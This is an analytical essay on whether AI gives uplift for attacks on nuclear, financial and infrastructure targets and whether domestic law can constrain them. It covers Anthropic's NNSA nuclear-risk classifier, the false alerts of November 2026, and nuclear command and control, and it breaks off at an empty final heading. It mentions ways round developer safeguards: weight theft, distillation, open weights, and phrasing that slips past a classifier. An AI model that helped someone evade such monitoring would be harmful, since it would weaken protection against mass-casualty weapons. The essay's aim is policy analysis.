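# AI-enabled attacks on nuclear systems, banks and infrastructure, and whether regulation can stop states that ignore it

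## The worry, the actors and the reach of a national law

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses an artificial intelligence model for part of the work, such as finding a flaw in software, writing code to exploit it, composing a message that fools an employee, or explaining a technical subject. Governments, banks and AI companies worry chiefly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about three kinds of target: nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, the financial system, and infrastructure such as power grids and waterworks. Much of the public argument is about the claim that advanced AI makes catastrophic attacks on these targets easier and that domestic rules will not stop the states and groups most likely to attempt them.

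A person can accept either part of the worry without the other. Someone who accepts the first may still think that a well-made law would deal with most of the danger. The two parts also need different evidence. The first depends on uplift, which is how much AI adds to what an attacker could do with other available means. A model that only repeats what is in a library book provides no uplift. The second depends on which people and companies a government can reach with its laws.

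### Early statements of the claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the worry about AI-enabled attacks to a room full of bankers in July 2025, when an audience member asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he began with the case in which "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and misuses it before anyone else has a version strong enough to defend against it. His examples were an adversary of the United States that designs a bioweapon, takes down the power grid, or breaks into the financial system and empties everyone's accounts. He said such an attack would be hard to imagine without "significantly superhuman intelligence". His forecast was therefore about a future system, and he claimed only that the biological and cyber capabilities of 2025's models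 were "getting quite significant".

Earlier in the same conversation, Altman came close to the second part when he said that OpenAI had held back some of its technology for imitating voices, but that "some bad actor is going to release it". A rule that binds only some companies has the same weakness as one company's restraint, because other companies can still release the technology. But Altman was talking about software that can fool a bank's voice check, which he called "not a super difficult thing to do". His remark is much weaker evidence about technology that only a handful of laboratories can build.

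Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has spread his own and his children's money across three banks because he worries that a cyber attack might bring one down. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called Canadian banks extremely safe but said that an attacker inside a bank could sell the shares it holds for its customers. He expects that if one bank falls, the others "will very quickly get very careful". In another interview, quoted by My Money Blog, he said that such an attack in the next ten years would not surprise him. His precaution is good evidence that he takes the threat seriously, but weak evidence about the risk to banks. It also assumes that an attacker would hit the banks one at a time, and it would protect him less if all three ran the same flawed software. Hinton also claimed that cyber attacks had risen twelvefold between 2023 and 2024,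 probably because of language models, but he gave no source for the figure.

In *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, the Indian journalist R. Jagannathan (2026) argues that governments now regard AI as critical to their security and power, so they will not rein in their own technology companies. At best, he says, they will stop those companies from harming their countries' citizens. He wants a global regulatory effort stronger than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but thinks its chances may be bleak. Hinton made the narrower complaint that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses, which he took as a sign that governments will regulate companies and people but not themselves. These are separate problems. Better drafting would not help if a government lacks the will to regulate, and a law that exempts military uses may work as its drafters intended without restricting armies.

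### What an attacker needs

Anyone who sets out to do serious damage has to get past six barriers: knowledge, skilled labour, time, money, materials, and access to the target. Software affects some of these far more than others. Altman suggested to the bankers that a software application that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents in 2030, while the price of an emergency parcel delivery might rise from $100 to $1,000, because robots that can climb stairs will take longer to arrive. His figures are guesses, but the contrast between software and physical work also applies to attackers.

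A model helps an attacker most directly with knowledge and labour. It can explain an unfamiliar system and answer follow-up questions that a textbook cannot. An agent (a model connected to tools, which carries out a task over many steps with little human direction) can do work that used to need a second or third specialist. This saves time, as well as any money that would have gone on salaries. Models help little with materials. They cannot supply enriched uranium, although they might help someone plan how to look for it. How much they help with access depends on the target. Software can find a machine that faces the internet and try to break in, but reaching one on an isolated network still takes an insider, a careless supplier or a visit in person.

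Most victims are of the first kind. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused valid account or a remote-access service. AI has so far added the most pressure where defences were already weak. A model can search for all of these openings or write the deceptive message, but attackers used these routes before they had AI. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak credentials and tricking people.

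The agency's own judgements have changed, though. In an early assessment looking ahead to 2025, the NCSC thought that AI helped mainly with scouting targets and deceiving people, and that more sophisticated uses were highly likely to stay with actors who had access to quality training data. By May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give intrusion capability to a wider range of state and non-state actors. Its annual review of November 2026 describes attacks as "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute". Computer Weekly reports that the agency expects attackers will likely use AI in 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical national infrastructure. These are graded likelihoods rather than measurements, but their direction is consistent. Laura Spiekerman, a founder of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy, likewise says in Axios' *AI's threat to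 your money* (2026) that AI makes fraud "so convincing and so cheap" that banks must rethink how they store money. She has a commercial interest in that claim, so it deserves some caution.

### Who attacks, and what for

Whether someone attacks depends on motive as well as ability. The table sorts possible attackers by what they usually want and what resources they have. The categories are simplified, and real groups can fit more than one.

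| Actor | Usual aim | Means | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Modest to good; many rent tools from other criminals | The attack has to pay; arrest |
| Terrorist groups | Deaths, fear, publicity | Usually small, with few specialists | Lack of means |
| State-backed groups (hackers who work for, or with the support of, a government) | Secrets, money or leverage for the sponsor | Good: salaries, time, protection at home | The sponsor's orders |
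| States | Military and political advantage | The largest, including materials | Retaliation |

Most of these actors want something they can get only from a working target. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a spy needs the network to keep running. An intruder hidden in another country's power grid can use the threat of a shutdown as leverage only while the grid still works. The NCSC (2024) referred back to an advisory it had co-signed on how Volt Typhoon, a group that Western governments tie to China, had compromised American critical infrastructure. States can also be after money, as in the theft of $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency in October 2026, which the FBI attributes to North Korea, according to TechCentral.ie's *A fake job, a fake nuke and a freezer set to 50C*. Other attacks seem intended to cause fear, such as the false alerts that reached phones in Ukraine and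 Russia a few days later. The Week's *Are we entering a new normal of cyberattack threats?* (2026) attributes the rise in disruptive hacks that autumn to both hostile states and criminal gangs.

The need to make money may already be holding some attackers back. Since April 2026, AI has helped technology companies find far more flaws in their software, yet successful break-ins have not risen in proportion. The security expert Tal Be'ery suspects that criminals are struggling to turn the flaws into money, according to Vesti.bg's *Кражба за $6 млрд. и фалшива ядрена тревога*, a Bulgarian summary of Guardian reporting. His explanation is a guess, and break-ins may simply rise later.

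Some actors do want destruction, most obviously terrorist groups. States at war also have reason to want it, because destroying a target then has value in itself. The NCSC's 2024 review noted Russia's use of destructive malware against Ukraine. An attack with limited aims can still cause widespread damage. NotPetya, malware released in 2017 against Ukrainian targets, spread to companies all over the world.

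AI's effect on the threat depends on whether an actor lacks the will or the means to attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, a state that can already black out a rival's capital, but doesn't because the rival would retaliate in kind, will probably continue to hold back. The worrying change is among groups that have the will but lack the means. Hinton drew the same contrast about engineered viruses. A government would fear retaliation and the virus spreading back to its own country, but a small cult that could raise a few million dollars might fear neither.

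The incident figures mostly cover attacks by hostile states, which have strong reasons to stop short of catastrophe. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of the NCSC said that hostile states are behind 75% of cyber attacks on British infrastructure, and the agency handled 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how close a cult is to carrying out its first attack.

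### Four routes to a capable model

An actor not bound by any AI law can still get AI in four ways, and each gives regulators a different target.

The easiest route is to use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and which customers use over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. A determined user can lie about who he is or open another account, but the developer can still monitor what he does, and a law can control this route more effectively than the others.

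The second is to steal or copy a model. A thief who breaks into the developer's network can take the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Someone without that access can still copy part of the model's ability by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The developer's security staff deal with theft, but copying looks like heavy use by an ordinary customer, so the developer has to recognise the pattern of use.

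The third route is to use an open-weight model, which requires no theft because the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model without the developer's consent. A government can restrict publication but cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

The fourth option, training one's own model, is by far the most expensive. It takes more specialised chips, data, engineers and electricity than cults and nearly all criminals can obtain. Several states and large companies can do it, but they need chips, which are the input other governments can most easily withhold.

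If a ban cuts off access to hosted models, people will turn to the next best alternative, so the ban's effect depends on how good the alternatives are. If the best open-weight model were a year behind the best hosted one, a perfect ban would give defenders about a year to repair their systems. If the gap were a month, the ban would hardly be worth the trouble.

### Jurisdiction and the non-compliant state

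Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and events. Lawyers separate the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it, and the difference matters a lot for AI. A parliament can make it a crime for a foreigner abroad to attack a domestic bank, but the police cannot arrest him there unless the country he is in agrees.

A law on AI developers partly avoids this problem because it can work without anyone catching the attacker. It binds a company with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country, which a court can fine, and the company then blocks the attacker's access wherever he lives. This fails when the developer is abroad and does no business in the country, when the model's weights are already public, or when the attacker is a government with its own model.

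A state can "ignore" regulation in three ways. It may never accept a rule. Russia, for example, never signed the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention. It may accept a rule and break it, for example by signing a limit on some military use of AI and continuing that use in secret. Or its own agencies may follow the rule while it shelters hackers who don't, by declining to investigate or extradite them. Diplomats can do no more than offer better terms to a state that never accepted the rule. Detecting secret violations requires some means of inspection. Before a victim can put pressure on a state that shelters hackers, it needs attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack and how confident it is in that finding.

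### What a leaky law can do

Suppose 1,000 groups want to carry out a catastrophic attack. (All the numbers here are invented.) Without AI, 10 of them (1%) are able to. With AI, 100 (10%) are, an increase of 90. If a law then denies AI to half of those 90, it stops 45 groups. That leaves 55 able to attack, including the 10 that never needed AI and the 45 that the law did not reach.

Both sides can cite this result, because the law has cut the number of groups able to attack by 45% but left five and a half times as many as before AI. The claim that regulation cannot stop them is true if stopping them means getting back to ten groups, but false if it means reducing the number that can attack. A stricter law that reached 90% of the newly able groups would leave 19, and one that reached all of them would still leave the original ten.

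The count treats every group as equally dangerous, which probably overstates the law's effect. If 85 of the 90 newly able groups are small and could each do one unit of damage, while the other five are state-backed and could each do 100, AI has added 585 units of possible damage. State-backed groups have more ways to get a model. If the 45 groups the law stops are therefore all small, it removes 45 of the 585 units, or less than 8%. But if fear of retaliation made the five state-backed groups a hundred times less likely to attack than the small ones, each would add the same expected damage as a small group, and the law would again remove half of the added danger.

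## Help with building a nuclear weapon: the filter Anthropic made with a US nuclear agency

Building a nuclear weapon depends more on materials than any other attack in the public argument about AI. A model cannot supply those materials, but it might explain how a weapon works. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a filter to detect users who may be seeking such help. It built the filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The filter checks conversations with a hosted model, so it does not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. How much that gap matters depends on how much any chatbot could help someone build a bomb.

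### Why Anthropic needed the government

A software company can check whether its model writes working malware by running the code in a closed test. It can't check a nuclear weapon design that way, so a tester has to know the classified answer to judge whether the model's answer is right.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that pushed its own model to produce a good design might therefore create a secret it had no right to hold.

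Government staff did the probing instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began to "red team" Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, with experts trying to make it give dangerous answers. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. Anthropic says that after a year of testing, the agency gave it a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

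Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Such systems usually give each conversation a score and flag those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more innocent ones.

The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated these from examples that the NNSA supplied (more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and tested it again.

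### What the test scores mean

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign.

The filter missed 5.2% of harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, so missed harmful prompts account for the entire 3.8% error rate. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test (0.038 divided by 0.052), or about 220 of the 300 prompts, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

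Real traffic has the opposite mix, because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear matters is a student, a patient, a reporter or someone who has just read the news. If 100 out of a million such conversations were harmful (these numbers are invented), the classifier would flag about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are genuine |
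|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

All four rates are compatible with zero false alarms on 80 harmless prompts. Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic found that it had wrongly flagged some related conversations. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, showed that these were about current events. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for live use. A high rate would be tolerable if a flag led only to a second review, but much less so if it led to a closed account or a report to the police.

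The classifier's 5.2% miss rate may matter less because planning a bomb would take more than one conversation. If misses were independent, a user would get three harmful conversations past the classifier only about once in 7,000 tries. But they probably aren't independent, since a disguise that works once is likely to work again. Anthropic's own testers triggered the classifier without knowing it was there, which is encouraging, but they used deliberately alarming prompts that a careful proliferator would avoid.

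Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the effort "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to guard. Her objection depends on the assumption that a bomb designer needs secrets, an assumption the US government tested sixty years earlier.

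### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centres of nuclear weapon design, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has released a redacted version of the record.

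The laboratory's supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally give away an answer through a facial expression. The team chose a plutonium weapon, partly because it was the harder problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. It was too big for a missile but would fit in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited their report, eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

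This counts against Khlaaf's objection. A model trained only on public text has been trained on the kind of material Dobson and Selden used, and on much that has been published since. But it also limits how much AI can help, since a small, able team could already produce a credible design with a library and some computer time.

The experiment sets that baseline only for very good physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and nobody built the device. So a model might plausibly make up for a missing expert by answering the questions that a weaker team would get stuck on, and it could save some of the three person-years.

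Frank doubted that written information was enough. He told officials that a stolen set of blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Historians of technology call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by working alongside others who already have it. A chatbot is more useful than a blueprint because it can answer questions, but it is still a poor substitute for a colleague who can see that a part is wrong.

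### Why fissile material is the main barrier

A weapons programme has to obtain fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction), design a device, build it and deliver it to a target. Lack of information is the main obstacle only in design. Information helps with building too, but building also takes workshops, practice and skilled workers. A terrorist may need only a truck to deliver the device, whereas a state that wants to deter its enemies usually needs a missile and a warhead small enough to fit on it, which is a separate large engineering project.

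Making the material for a nuclear weapon requires industrial facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a country needs an enrichment plant to raise that share to weapons-usable levels. It gets plutonium by running a reactor and then chemically separating the plutonium from the spent fuel.

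*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a significant quantity is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often assume it is, and that the US Department of Energy works with a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium. A lower significant quantity would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, but would make little difference to a group that has no plutonium and no reactor.

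The IAEA's time estimates also support this. If a state already had the right metal, with its factories ready and every other part of the weapon built and tested, it would need seven to ten days to make the finished metal components. It would need three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium, the kind used in most power stations. These estimates exclude the years it would take to build the factories.

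Livermore's cost estimates from the 1960s also show that making the material takes far more people and money than designing the weapon. Two or three physicists did the design. The plants to make plutonium for five to ten weapons a year would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars, with a staff of several hundred. If a country needs eight years to produce its material and three to finish a design, and does both at once, an AI model that cuts the design work to three months would not get it a bomb any sooner.

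The exception is a group that steals or buys its uranium or plutonium. Getting the material is the stage where a model helps least, and a model might help with the problems that remain. Asked decades later about terrorists building a bomb, Selden thought it "certainly possible" if they were technically savvy and had a lot of resources. A good model reduces how technically savvy they need to be, so guards and locks on existing stocks of uranium and plutonium matter more as AI improves, whatever happens to AI law.

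### A cult and a smuggling network

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the closest real case to the small, rich and undeterred group that Hinton worries about. It had plenty of money and trained scientists among its members. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where it looked for uranium. It also enquired about nuclear weapons in Russia, but never came close to getting one. It grew anthrax, but its attack failed because it used a harmless vaccine strain. Its chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, which members released on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

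The cult thus failed with two of its three kinds of weapon. Better advice might have corrected its mistake with anthrax, but would not have provided the mine and enrichment plant, or the seller, that the cult needed to get uranium.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan got much further because he dealt in hardware as well as knowledge. In the 1970s he took designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from his job in the Netherlands, and he knew which firms supplied the parts. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on those designs. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using front companies and workshops in several countries to get round export controls.

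Libya bought parts, machines and even documents on weapon design, but when it gave up its programme in December 2003 it had assembled only a small number of the thousands of centrifuges it had ordered. It had too few engineers to make full use of what it had bought. An AI model that could coach an inexperienced team through assembly might have helped Libya more than it would have helped Pakistan, which had the engineers, or Aum Shinrikyo, which had no centrifuges to assemble.

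### How developers rank the danger

AI developers put biology well ahead of nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which abilities of a model need safeguards, makes biological and chemical weapons a "Tracked Category". OpenAI measures a model's abilities in such a category each time it releases one that the policy covers, and prepares safeguards in advance. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "Research Category", in which the company is still working out what to measure. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

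A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in making a known agent. A novice who has a pathogen can grow more of it, but no instructions will let him turn a few grams of uranium into more.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists the obstacles to a nuclear weapon as classified expertise, specialised equipment and access to fissile material. It adds that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Ranking the nuclear danger low on these grounds relies partly on physical obstacles that make it seem small and partly on not knowing how large it is. OpenAI's risk tiers for this area nominally cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical ones,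 so a model could become much better at weapon physics without reaching a higher tier.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure nuclear uplift directly, by comparing how well people do on weapons-related tasks with and without a model. The NNSA has tested Claude, but Anthropic's announcement gives scores for the classifier and no measure of how much the model itself could help. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models' policy preferences, which reveal little about whether a model could help an engineer. It examines how models from eight families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, lean on choices about escalation, proliferation and arms control. Their answers on proliferation vary a good deal with the country in the scenario.

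### What AI might do for a state

Terrorists lack nuclear material, but a determined government can build the plants to make it. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could help such a government at nearly every stage. Language models may stand in for scarce specialists and guide decisions about centrifuges, reactors and reprocessing. Simulation can replace some of the tests that foreign intelligence services might notice. AI combined with 3D printing might let a country make parts it would otherwise have to buy abroad, where export controls could stop the purchase. Companies train models to be good at mathematics and engineering in general, so the models gain these useful abilities without anyone intending to build a tool for bomb-makers.

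They worry about secrecy as much as speed. They use two index numbers, P for the technology that helps a country build a bomb unseen and D for the technology that helps others detect it. P starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits set by material and physics. D starts at 50 and rises in two steps to 59. In the model, countries begin secret programmes at a rate of one every twenty years. Others almost always detect these programmes while D is well ahead, but detect only one in ten once P is well ahead.

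Over ten years, the model gives 0.17 undetected attempts if the enabling technology doubles about every three years, 0.26 if it doubles about every two, and 0.40 if it doubles every seven months, as some AI abilities have. Nearly all of the difference comes from when P overtakes D. From then on, there are about 0.045 undetected attempts a year (0.05 attempts, 90% of which go undetected). In the fastest case, P overtakes D after about 1.1 years, and the remaining 8.9 years at that rate give 0.40 undetected attempts. In the slowest, this happens after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years give 0.17.

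Allison and Herzog reasonably call the index a way of organising thought, not a prediction. They chose the starting values for plausibility, and they assume that the ability to hide a weapons programme could grow as fast as AI itself. The arithmetic therefore shows how serious things would become if AI helped proliferators that much, but it isn't evidence that AI does. In a version where weak detection tempts more countries to try, the fastest case rises to 1.44 undetected attempts. A large investment in detection lowers that only to 0.90, so they also look to export controls, restrictions on model weights and ways of making countries want the bomb less.

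One objection is that a chatbot would add little to a serious nuclear programme, which already employs expert physicists. According to Allison and Herzog, the scholar Montgomery makes a related argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their weapons programmes because the work is complex and their institutions are weak. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is different because states are likely to have people who already know how to use it. That is probably true of the software, but people who can use it may not be able to run an enrichment plant.

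Their own figures also support the reply. They count about ten technologically advanced countries that know the complete process for making fissile material and have not built a bomb. Those countries have chosen not to build one, and a better model would not obviously change that choice. The stronger worry is a country in Libya's position, with money and a supplier but too few engineers. AI could shorten its path by years, although AI also helps analysts search satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden plant. Anthropic's filter would hardly slow such a country, because it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. The country would still have to get the centrifuge parts past export controls.

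## The false nuclear alerts in Russia and Ukraine, November 2026

Someone who wants a nuclear explosion but cannot build a bomb might try to trick a country that has one into using it. On the night of 1 November 2026, hackers sent false nuclear warnings to phones in Ukraine. About three hours later, people in Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, received similar warnings. Neither set of alerts came close to causing a launch, because nuclear-armed states do not rely on phone apps to detect attacks.

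### The night of 1 November

Ukrainians use the Air Alert app for warnings of incoming Russian missiles and drones. At 10:47 p.m. it sent users in Kyiv a radiation warning. A minute later they received a casually worded message in Russian about a nuclear alert and an approaching Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, according to ABP Live's *Ukraine, Russia Report Cyberattack On Emergency Apps*, which relays BBC reporting. Warnings of a chemical attack and street fighting followed. Cybernews' *Hackers send fake nuclear attack alerts in Ukraine and Russia* puts the total at 122 false alerts in about seven minutes.

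The app's platform also connects to sirens, and alerts sounded in streets as far west as Zakarpattia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's air raid alert system hacked, Air Force says*. Loudspeakers in the Lviv region broadcast the radiation signal. Ukraine's air force denied the threat at 11:02 p.m., fifteen minutes after the first alert, and blamed Russia. The app sent its all-clear messages at 11:53 p.m.

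At 2:45 a.m. Moscow time, the mobile app of Russia's Emergencies Ministry sent people in 33 regions an alert that nuclear warheads were on their way to every part of the country. It advised them to stock up on food for three weeks and hide in their basements. The message was full of swearing, and the "delivery system" it named, the P1-SUN, is a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones, as The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* points out. The ministry said attackers had used a vulnerability in the app's administrative panel, according to CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked*. The ministry called the app a supplementary source of information and said its main warning system of sirens, text messages and broadcasts was working normally.

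Few people seem to have panicked. Kyiv residents played down the hack to Reuters, whose report appears in Interaksyon's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026). Some told CBS News they realised the alerts were fake after checking Telegram. One woman was "briefly terrified", according to The News International's *Ukraine emergency app sends fake nuclear and chemical attack alerts*.

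The false alerts may do lasting harm to people's trust in emergency apps. Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia and Ukraine emergency apps hacked with fake nuclear alerts* mentions a Russian user who deleted the ministry's app. In London Loves Business' *‘We'll watch this one very closely’*, Prerana Joshi, a cyber security expert at the Royal United Services Institute, asks whether people will believe the app once it is working again. In a country under regular bombardment, someone who ignores the next alert could die in a conventional air raid.

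### Who did it, and whether AI helped

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has said that his country hacked the Russian system. When an American interviewer asked him to confirm it, he replied "Yes, of course. We simply responded to their attack", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine responds to Russian cyberattack on air-raid alert system*. He did not say which agency or group carried out the hack. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian hacking group, had posted a screenshot of the Russian alert early that morning. On Zelensky's account, the false nuclear warning in Russia came from the country it was fighting, not from a third party trying to start a war between two others.

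There is less evidence about the first hack. Zelensky said that Ukrainian intelligence had established Russia's responsibility, but Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that the culprit was still unknown. A Russian group called Hitcore claimed the attack. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Хотел откровенные фотографии, а получил вредоносную программу*, its members say they posed online as a 17-year-old girl to befriend an administrator of the app, then got him to download a file containing malware. The app's developers say that the attackers got into the duty operator's workstation, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on the "Air Raid Alert" App*. This is consistent with Hitcore's account, but also with many other explanations.

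Neither government has publicly offered evidence that AI played any part. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, made only the general remark that the threat of cyber attacks grows as technologies "including AI" develop. An AI model could have written the imaginary girl's messages or helped to find the flaw in the Russian panel, but people have long been able to do both without AI. In February 2023, false air-raid warnings went out on radio and television in several Russian regions after hackers imitated a satellite signal, according to earlier Russian reporting cited by The Insider. On the present evidence, AI's contribution to the November 2026 attacks was zero or unknown, and a law on AI developers would not have stopped either attack.

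### How a nuclear-armed state decides that it is under attack

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear launch. The American version is the best documented. Its main steps, with approximate times, are these:

1. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket motor within about a minute of launch.
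2. Warning crews check that the sensors are working, compare the signal with known types of rocket, and tell commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. This takes a few minutes.
3. Ground radars detect the missiles once they rise above the horizon. For a long-range missile from Russia, that may be ten minutes or more after launch.
4. If the threat still looks real, senior officers brief the president on a conference call and set out his options. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so he might have less than ten minutes to decide if he wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them.
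5. If he orders a launch, he proves who he is with a code. The Pentagon's command centre sends out a short coded message, and the launch crews compare it with codes they keep in a safe. No crew member can launch alone.

The use of both infrared and radar is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight can fool an infrared sensor but not a radar, and a flock of birds might confuse a radar but has no rocket motor for an infrared sensor to detect. If both show the same missiles, it is much less likely that either is mistaken.

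The president can also wait, because American and Russian missile submarines at sea are very hard to find and either country could still retaliate after absorbing a first strike. A leader who trusts his submarines has time to find out whether an alarm is false, but he has less time if he fears losing most of his weapons or losing contact with them.

Information about an attack passes from military sensors to civil authorities and then to public alert apps on people's phones. No launch procedure uses these apps as a source. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told reporters that Air Alert has no connection to the military's command systems. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons. In Russia, officers who saw the fake alert could check their own satellite and radar data, which would have shown no missiles coming.

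An alert might still mislead a foreign government. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran a programme called RYaN to watch Western countries for signs of a surprise attack, including civil defence measures and blood donor drives. If a nuclear state suddenly told its citizens to take shelter, a nervous rival might conclude that the state was about to strike first and expected retaliation. The Russian alert was too crude to have this effect, and the ministry disowned it. A sober, well-written alert during a crisis would be more dangerous, especially if the attackers also blocked the official denial.

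### How earlier false alarms ended

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the sensors had detected nothing. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

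The Soviet Union had its own scare on 26 September 1983, at a time of much greater tension. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

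The false alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 resembled those of 2026 much more closely. During a drill, a state employee sent phones across the islands a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, although the military had established within minutes that there was no missile. Tension with North Korea was high, and many people believed they were about to die. But the false message came from a civil agency, so nobody had to stop a launch process.

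In 1979 and 1983 the error was inside the military warning system, which makes those cases far more serious. In both, somebody had a second source of evidence and enough time to consult it. This is only limited reassurance, because people can only draw lessons from the alarms that ended well, and the outcome in 1983 depended partly on who was on duty. Petrov later suggested that his civilian education had helped, and that a colleague with a purely military background might have passed the warning on as genuine. A third party that wanted a war would also time a false alarm to make war more likely, whereas a computer fault can happen at any time.

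### Breaking into command and control

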